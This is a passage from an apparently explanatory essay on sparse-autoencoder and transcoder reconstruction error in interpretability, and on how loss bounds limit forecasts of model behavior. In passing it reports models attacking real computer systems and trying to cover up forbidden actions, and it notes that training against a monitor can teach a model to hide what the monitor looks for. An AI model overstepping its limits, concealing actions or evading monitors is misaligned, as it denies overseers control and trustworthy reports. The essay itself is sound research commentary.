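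The gain is much larger when there are several SAEs in the model at once. Chen and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs inserted at evenly spaced layers:

| SAEs inserted | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With 15 SAEs, the original model performs close to chance, since assigning equal probability to each of its roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8. The adapted model with seven SAEs is only slightly worse than the original model with one.

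But the features now describe the adapted model. Chen and colleagues accept that this may rule the method out for some purposes, but argue that inserting an SAE already changes the model, and that LoRA brings its output closer to the original's. Their argument is good when the goal is to predict ordinary text, at least on average, although the loss got worse on 37% of individual tokens.

The adapted model may also respond differently from the original when someone changes a feature. Suppose the SAE has no feature for sarcasm but does have one for exaggerated praise, which often accompanies it. The adapted layers could learn to treat exaggerated praise as sarcasm. This would lower the average loss, but if someone suppressed the praise feature, the adapted model would stop detecting sarcasm while the original would still detect it.

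Chen and colleagues found that steering with SAE features worked slightly better in the adapted model. For instance, amplifying a feature for Donald Trump raised the probability of matching text more than it did in the original model. They count this as an improvement, and for steering it is. But to predict the original model's behavior, the adapted model needs to respond as strongly as the original does, so a larger response can be an error.

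### Linear components beside the features

The skip transcoders mentioned earlier send the MLP's input through a plain linear map, $W_{\text{skip}}$, alongside the features:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b.$$

If a linear map is added, the features only have to account for what the map misses. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not raise the replacement score.

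Engels and colleagues propose a similar addition to SAEs, a low-rank dense side channel, because a linear map can predict much of the error. They did not build one, but their measurements give a rough idea of the possible gain. In the SAE with 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linearly predictable part was about half of the total error. Restoring all of it, which is more than a low-rank channel would do, would reduce the unexplained variance from about 31% to roughly 16%. It might also remove about half of the increase in loss, since both parts of the error raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

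The matrix's rank must be limited because an unrestricted matrix could copy the activation, leaving nothing for the features to reconstruct. Even a low-rank matrix carries activity that nobody has described. It replaces an unexplained constant with an unexplained linear function of the input, which helps with forecasting because the function can be evaluated on new prompts, but doesn't help anyone understand what the model is representing.

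### Predicting the error from earlier features

Engels and colleagues' regressions on SAE outputs from earlier components, which predicted 6 to 10% of the error, could also give the error node in a circuit some incoming edges from readable features. The gain is small, because removing 10% of the variance leaves an error with $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 95\%$ of its original length, and edge weights are proportional to length. Engels and colleagues did not measure the effect on the model's loss. The regression also connects every earlier feature to the error through a dense matrix, so the new edges would need pruning to be readable.

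### Matching outputs or matching activations

The better objective depends partly on what the reconstruction is for. Braun and colleagues argue that an SAE should explain the model's performance, so its training should target performance directly. They acknowledge the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimize it, but reply that an explanation is still better if it accounts for more of the model's behavior. Training on squared error rewards the dictionary for representing variation even when that variation has no effect. For example, ordinary SAEs devoted hundreds of features to one such direction in GPT-2.

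The argument for matching activations is that many different internal computations can produce the same output. If an SAE is trained only on the output, a researcher who traces a circuit through it may be studying a computation that the original model never uses. However, improving the output doesn't always make the activations match less well. Chen and colleagues found that their adapted model's activations were slightly closer to the original's than before the adaptation.

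Matching activations doesn't guarantee the right computation either. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* tested this by mixing layers from the reasoning model with layers from its copy. Training normally included an extra term called the bridging loss. Without it, the copy's activations still had a low squared error, but the mixed models' outputs were substantially further from the reasoning model's. The remaining errors apparently lay in directions that affect the other model's layers.

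Training a transcoder to predict a layer's output from its input may constrain the features better than training an SAE to reconstruct the layer's activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two in a model built so that researchers know its true features. The transcoder had a normalized squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE, even though the transcoder has the harder task. The average cosine similarity between learned and true output directions was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. However, 0.709 is still far from exact recovery, and the first Gemma Scope transcoders did worse than SAEs on a real language model.

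Combining objectives seems to work better than using either alone. Karvonen found that KL divergence with squared error worked better than KL divergence alone, and Braun and colleagues' combined version had the lowest rise in loss of the three SAEs in the table above. Still, all of these objectives compare the copy with the original on undisturbed text, and none directly trains the copy to respond correctly when someone changes a feature.

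### Training for the right response

One way to do that is to match derivatives. The Jacobian of an MLP is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so it describes how the MLP responds to any small change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, mentions Jacobian matching as a proposed remedy for transcoders that give the right output by the wrong mechanism. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

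$$\mu\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{TC}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

This penalty would detect the shortcut in the small four-input network from the previous section. When both pairs of inputs differ, the real second-layer neuron has a derivative of 1 with respect to $e$. The cross-layer transcoder computes that neuron's value directly from the first layer, so the corresponding derivative is 0. The penalty is therefore positive even though the outputs match exactly.

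The penalty can miss some errors because derivatives describe only infinitesimal changes. A JumpReLU feature slightly below its threshold has a derivative of zero, yet a small increase in its input can switch on its whole contribution. Comparing full Jacobians also takes a lot of computation, since each one has about 12.8 million entries per token for an MLP with 3,584 inputs and outputs.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how well existing transcoders match these derivatives, comparing six Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters with small sets of the models' own neurons. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity with the full MLP's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons'. Nearly all of the transcoders' accuracy came from features that closely resembled single neurons. The best possible approximation of similar complexity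 was only slightly better than the neurons, so Jacobian matching could bring transcoders up to the neurons' level in late layers, but probably not much higher.

### Models that need less replacing

If a model's own parts were readable, they would not need to be reconstructed. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes training new models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers can then explain a simple behavior with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A well-known 2022 circuit for a behavior of similar complexity had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained.

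These circuits need no dictionary, but they describe a model trained from scratch rather than one already in use. According to the essay, the method cannot scale to the most capable models by itself, and randomly chosen neurons are much less readable than those in the selected circuits. The essay proposes linking a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow set of inputs, but any mismatch between the two would be a new kind of reconstruction error.

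Ordinary models may also need less replacing than researchers have assumed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a few neurons at a time do most of an MLP's computation and that people can describe those neurons briefly. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports one of their results: removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, or about 0.06 nats for a model with a loss of 2 nats. These models send each token through only some of their MLPs, but the remaining 8% could still include many neurons. If a token passes through 10,000 neurons in a layer, 800 remain, compared with fewer than 100 features in many SAEs.

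Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that what a neuron adds to the output can be simpler than what activates it. This is their reply to the usual objection that each neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a forecast based on a single neuron would often fail.

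Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. On this view, training a dictionary introduces error to solve a problem the network mostly doesn't have. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Low loss after pruning is not enough to establish it, because a small set of neurons can preserve the output without being easy to understand.

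### How much effort to spend on better dictionaries

Some researchers think that reducing reconstruction error is the wrong goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction at a given sparsity. But it was unclear what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error had to be for any particular use.

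They say they learned more from tasks with a clear result. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but it mostly did not. Shi and colleagues describe a result that makes the usual scores look even less informative. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

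The OpenAI essay defends the more ambitious aim, arguing that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. It also argues that there is plenty of room to measure progress, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. Improvements that take little compute, such as Karvonen's, fit this aim well because smaller error nodes reduce the risk of missing something important in a circuit.

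One commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The commenter had once been more optimistic about approximate answers, but had found that models often compensate when someone removes a part, which makes the effect of the removal hard to predict. Another commenter replied that simpler methods are also limited, because optimizing a model against a monitor encourages it to hide what the monitor looks for.

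Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed circuit tracing, has also shifted away from its long-standing main aim of understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved toward work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

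Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if dictionaries were improving quickly. But Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Such translations can also leave things out, and readers can't tell from the text alone how much is missing.

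## Does downstream loss bound the precision of a forecast?

A researcher can forecast the original model's probabilities on a new prompt by running the replacement model without error correction. If the loss caused by reconstruction error is measured as a KL divergence, a small loss guarantees accurate forecasts, within limits, but a large loss doesn't rule out accurate forecasts for most of the questions a forecaster is likely to ask.

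Let $A$ be any set of outputs, such as all the tokens that could begin a refusal. Its probability is $P(A)$ under the original and $Q(A)$ under the copy. The forecasting error is $|P(A) - Q(A)|$, and its largest value over all sets is the total variation distance, $\text{TV}(P, Q)$.

### From KL divergence to forecasting error

Pinsker's inequality connects the two quantities:

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \;\le\; \text{TV}(P, Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)}.$$

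A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the error for any event to 0.10, and a divergence of 0.1 nats limits it to 0.22.

The proof reduces every question to a yes-or-no question by merging all the tokens into two groups, $A$ and everything else. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) calls this step simple but deep. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes can never increase the KL divergence. In the earlier example with drinks, where the altered model swapped the probabilities of "coffee" and "juice", the divergence was 0.42 nats. If we ask only whether the next word is "coffee", it falls to 0.31 nats.

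The remaining step compares two numbers, $a = P(A)$ and $b = Q(A)$. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) gives a short argument for this case. As a function of $a$, the two-outcome divergence has zero value and zero slope at $a = b$, and its second derivative, $1/[a(1-a)]$, is never below 4. The divergence is therefore at least $2(a-b)^2$, and solving for $|a-b|$ gives the inequality.

The limit on error for the full set of probabilities also applies to coarser predictions, such as whether the next word is positive or negative in tone, because these only merge tokens into groups. The actual error can come close to this limit. If the original gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the error to 0.101, and the actual error is 0.1.

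The same formula holds for averages over prompts, because the average of several numbers' square roots is never larger than the square root of their average. Lindsey and colleagues' uncorrected GPT-2 copy, with its divergence of 0.20 nats after further training, therefore has an average error of at most 0.32 on any yes-or-no question about the next token, which is a weak guarantee for a forecaster.

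The limit is even weaker for rare events because it applies to the absolute error. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 nats and the copy gives some harmful output a probability of 0.1%. Under Pinsker's inequality, the true probability could be as high as 10%. Solving the two-outcome formula directly lowers that maximum to about 1.2%, which is still 12 times the forecast.

The bound is tighter when the copy overestimates a rare event. For a true probability $a$ below the forecast $b$, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) includes a refined version of Pinsker's inequality that replaces $2(a-b)^2$ with $(a-b)^2/(2b)$. With a divergence of 0.001 nats and a forecast of 5%, the refined version gives a lower bound of 4% on the true probability, compared with 2.8% from Pinsker's inequality.

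### Forecasting a whole answer

Everything so far concerns one token. For a longer text the divergences add up. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over the texts the original writes gives the chain rule,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{text}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{token } t \mid \text{text so far})\right].$$

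At 0.02 nats per token, 50 tokens give a total of 1 nat and a limit of 0.71. From 2 nats on, Pinsker's inequality allows any error at all, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is an alternative that always stays below 1:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1 - \exp\!\left(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)\right)}.$$

| Tokens | Total divergence (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
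|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.99998 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to 1.594 nats, or about 80 tokens in this example. Beyond that, Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter, but a bound of 0.99998 has no practical use.

A small error in the same direction at every token can make a forecast about a long text this bad, so loose inequalities are not the only cause. Suppose the original writes "yes" or "no" with equal probability 50 times, while the copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 each time. The divergence is about 0.02 nats per token. The chance of at least 28 yeses is 24% for the original and 77% for the copy. After 500 tokens, the chance of at least 275 yeses is about 1% for the original and 99% for the copy.

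Many behaviors, however, depend on only a small part of the text. If the first ten tokens settle whether an answer is a refusal, only the divergence over those tokens matters. Here that is 0.2 nats, which limits the error to 0.32 however long the answer is. A forecaster who sees the original model's text so far and predicts only the next token has a tighter limit, which averages 0.10 throughout the answer, but can't predict the whole answer in advance.

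### Where the guarantee stops

The copy can be useless on some prompts even when the average divergence is small. Markov's inequality limits how many, because the share of prompts with a divergence of at least $c$ is no more than the average divided by $c$. With an average of 0.02 nats, at most 10% of prompts can reach 0.2 nats. At most 1% can reach 2 nats, so forecasts could still be worthless on one prompt in a hundred.

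In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how far typical and worst cases differ for three published circuits. One of these explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a necklace to". For this circuit, they replaced all activity outside it with activity from another, randomly chosen sentence, then compared the output with the full model's on a million pairs of sentences. The average divergence was 5.15 nats, the 99.9th percentile was 10.81, and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit.

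These divergences are far larger than those of a good replacement model, because the substituted activity comes from an unrelated sentence. The clustering of failures matters more here than their size. If a replacement model fails on a recognizable topic, forecasts about that topic will be bad every time, however good the average is.

Testing more prompts gives better information than Markov's inequality. The worst of 59 random prompts lies above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 fall below it is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. For the 99th percentile, the worst of 299 prompts is enough. Discarding the worst half percent of the sample gives a less pessimistic estimate, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that this takes 1,049 prompts. These figures hold only if future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

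Most published figures don't give the divergence that the chain rule requires, which is a KL divergence averaged over text the original model generates. Many papers report the rise in cross-entropy instead, which can be zero even when the two models' predictions differ. Papers that do report a KL divergence usually measure it on web text, and the dictionary may reconstruct a chat model's activations better or worse there than on the model's own answers.

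The guarantee doesn't cover interventions or new kinds of prompts. Testing a copy on ordinary text puts no limit on how far it diverges from the original model on prompts such as the scrambled malware request. Suppressing a feature changes both models, and the divergence between the unmodified models puts no limit on the divergence between the modified ones. The lookup-table transcoder for the four-input network had no loss on any of the 16 possible inputs, but it still gave the wrong answer when someone changed a neuron.

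Adding the errors back as constants removes the loss on one prompt, but the same constants don't help on the next prompt and could even hurt. Suppose the errors on two prompts are unrelated and average to zero. If someone reuses the first prompt's constants on the second, the remaining error is the difference between the two errors, and its mean squared length is twice that of the uncorrected error.

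### From the copy to a human forecast

Someone who predicts behavior by reading a graph or a list of feature descriptions, without running the copy, can make a forecast that differs from the copy's output, which in turn differs from the original's. Total variation distances obey the triangle inequality, but KL divergences do not, as *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) points out. So if the copy's output is within 0.10 of the original's in total variation, and the reader's forecast is within 0.30 of the copy's output, the forecast is within 0.40 of the original's output. The copy's loss reflects only the gap of up to 0.10 between the copy and the original, not the reader's added error.

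Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested how much can be lost when a transcoder's features are described in words. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, and had a language model write a short description of each feature. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, then read the descriptions and the text and predicted how active each feature should be. These predictions replaced the output of the transcoder's encoder.

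With the transcoder alone, the model's loss matched that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. When the descriptions replaced the encoder, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15%, which is about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero.

The main reason was false positives. The descriptions correctly ruled out about 80% of inactive features but wrongly marked the other 20% as active, which is over 6,500 features when only 32 should be active. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to match how often each feature is really active, which removed many false positives but also some correct predictions. Relying on single-sentence descriptions is a harsh test, since a person studying one graph can also look at examples. Still, Ameisen and colleagues warn that people's interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features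 activate.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make an explanation less misleading to readers. Some newer systems translate an activation into text and train on how well another network can rebuild the activation from the text alone. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated this training on three open models and found that false claims in the text became more common as reconstruction improved.

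### Why a large loss allows good forecasts

A large loss does mean a bad forecast when the task is to give a probability for every possible next token and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the token that the original writes. The average penalty for using the copy's probabilities instead of the original's is then exactly the KL divergence. But few people need to forecast every token. They want to know whether the model will refuse, which option it will choose, or whether it will mention a certain fact.

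The 0.3-nat rise in cross-entropy that Bushnaq considered substantial means that the probability of the true next token falls to $e^{-0.3} \approx 74\%$ of its former value, as a geometric average over tokens. The fall could be the same for every token, or it could come entirely from a tenth of them, where the probability falls to 5% of its former value, while the rest don't change. In that case, a behavior that never depends on the affected tokens would be as predictable as before.

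Errors can also miss a behavior while changing every probability the model gives. Suppose the original answers a question with these probabilities, and the copy gets the capitalization backwards:

| Token | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| yes | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| no | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The divergence is $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$ nats, which is very large for one token. But both models give an affirmative answer a probability of 0.6, so the forecast of the answer is exact. Merging tokens can remove any amount of divergence, and the data-processing inequality sets no lower limit on what remains.

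Very small probabilities can have a similar effect. If the original gives one token a probability of 1% and the copy gives it one in a billion, this alone can produce a divergence of 0.15 nats, even if no event's probability is off by more than one percentage point.

In the circuit tests on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", which GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year, the largest divergence between the circuit and the full model was 5.31 nats. But in all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined, the two had the same most likely output, so the circuit would have correctly predicted the model's top answer. Most of the worst cases began with a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid continuations. The substituted activity came from sentences with an early year, which pushed the circuit toward a much wider range of numbers.

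When a forecast is of an overall rate, errors on individual requests can cancel. Suppose the original model has a 50% chance of refusing each of 1,000 borderline requests, while the copy gives a 70% chance of refusal for half of them and 30% for the rest. Each forecast is off by 20 points, but the expected total of 500 refusals is correct.

Systematic errors are even easier to deal with, because a forecaster can learn to correct them. Suppose the copy is consistently underconfident, and its log-odds for a refusal are always half the original's. When the copy gives a 73% chance of refusal, the original gives 88%, and when the copy gives 88%, the original gives 98%. A forecaster who learns this by comparing the two models on some test prompts can double the copy's log-odds to get the right probabilities on new ones. In the extreme case, a copy that always outputs "yes" when the original outputs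 "no", and the reverse, has a very high loss, but anyone who knows this can use it to predict the original perfectly.

Karvonen's short fine-tune shows that some of the loss in real dictionaries is correctable. But the fine-tune changed the dictionary itself, so it doesn't measure how much a forecaster could gain by adjusting only the output.

No such correction can restore information that the copy lacks. If the copy gives identical outputs for two prompts that the original answers differently, no rule applied to those outputs can tell the prompts apart. I think the limit on a forecast therefore depends on how much the copy's activity reveals about the particular behavior, and that downstream loss is at best a rough proxy for this.

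### What proofs can guarantee

Defenders of the claim can reply that these are lucky cases, and that an explanation should be judged by how much accuracy it can guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this idea precise by turning an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the values that would reduce accuracy most. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

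They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is simple: the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The more a proof relied on this explanation instead of checking inputs, the less computation it took, and the less it guaranteed:

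| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Splits the network into three paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding terms | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Small unexplained terms caused much of the looseness in the bounds. The matrix that determines the attention scores is a product of several matrices, and its strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the whole product by this pattern leaves little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks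 that fitted the explanation more closely tended to give stronger guarantees.

This supports a version of the claim about guarantees rather than forecasts. The explanation of these same networks ignores the effect of word order on attention. When Gross and colleagues set that effect to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%, essentially the same as before. Ignoring it would therefore have had little effect on the accuracy of a forecast, but a proof has to allow for the largest error it could cause.

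The gap widens with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works out how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features describe several layers at once. The bound $\varepsilon_\ell$ on the error after layer $\ell$ follows from the one before it:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \eta_\ell.$$

Here $\eta_\ell$ is the new error at that layer, and $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If each of 17 layers adds an error of 1 and can at most double the distance, the final bound is $2^{17} - 1 = 131{,}071$. If instead the errors point in unrelated directions and no layer stretches them, their sum has a length of about 4.1.

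For current crosscoders, the bound is too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, but it is informative within a single MLP layer. Part of the error in that layer comes from several features acting on the same neuron, which makes their joint effect hard to bound without a lot of compute. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction, so training can make the errors easier to handle in a proof.

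Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead certify a bound on the reconstruction error itself over a region of inputs, such as one containing the activations produced by replacing words with synonyms. A verification program finds a number $\delta$ that no coordinate of the error exceeds anywhere in the region. Training an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with this goal cut the certified bound by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%.

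Unlike an average, a certified bound covers every input in the region. But it limits the error in the activation rather than in the model's output. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an error of up to 1 in every coordinate can have a Euclidean length of almost 28, and bounding its effect on the final probabilities would require propagating it through all the later layers. Ladner and Althoff also can't yet give a guarantee for the whole model, because the regions they can verify are too small to connect one layer to the next. For layer 6, the region would have to be about five times larger. They also find that rewording a sentence can considerably change which features are most active, partly because the model itself is fragile.

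Other certificates cover narrower statements. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend observations about attention, such as which positions receive the most, from a single input to a region around it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which Ladner and Althoff describe as work on vision models, searches for circuits with provable guarantees. Such guarantees would help a forecaster generalize from one prompt to similar ones, but they provide little information about very different prompts.

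Unexplained error severely limits what anyone can currently prove about a model. Forecasts don't have to be equally limited, because errors in real networks rarely combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with arguments about typical cases.

### Error bars for individual prompts

A forecaster could also accept the error and try to predict where it will be large. Engels and colleagues' regressions predict the error's squared length well from the activation, so a forecaster could give each forecast an error bar that widens with the predicted length. The usefulness of such error bars is an inference from their result and needs a separate test.

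If it worked, the average loss would no longer set the precision of every forecast. Suppose an average divergence of 0.02 nats comes from 90% of prompts at 0.002 nats and 10% at 0.182 nats. A forecaster who can't tell the two groups apart has only the average limit of 0.10. One who can has a limit of 0.03 for the first group and 0.30 for the second, and knows to distrust forecasts for the second.

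The main obstacle to setting an error bar is that an error's effect on a behavior depends on its direction as well as its length. The regressions predict the full error vector less well than they predict its length.

A forecaster could avoid this problem by calibrating the error bars on behavior directly. They would sort a few thousand test prompts into groups by predicted error length, measure how often the copy and the original disagree in each group, and use those rates for new prompts. If the rates hardly differ between groups, the predicted length is useless for forecasting that behavior, even if its $R^2$ is high.

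Anyone who has the original's activation can subtract the reconstruction and measure the error exactly, so predicting the error is useful only when the forecaster has just the copy's activity. Earlier errors have already altered that activity, whereas the regression was fitted to the original's activity on ordinary text. The regression may also be least reliable on the unusual prompts where a forecaster most needs a warning.
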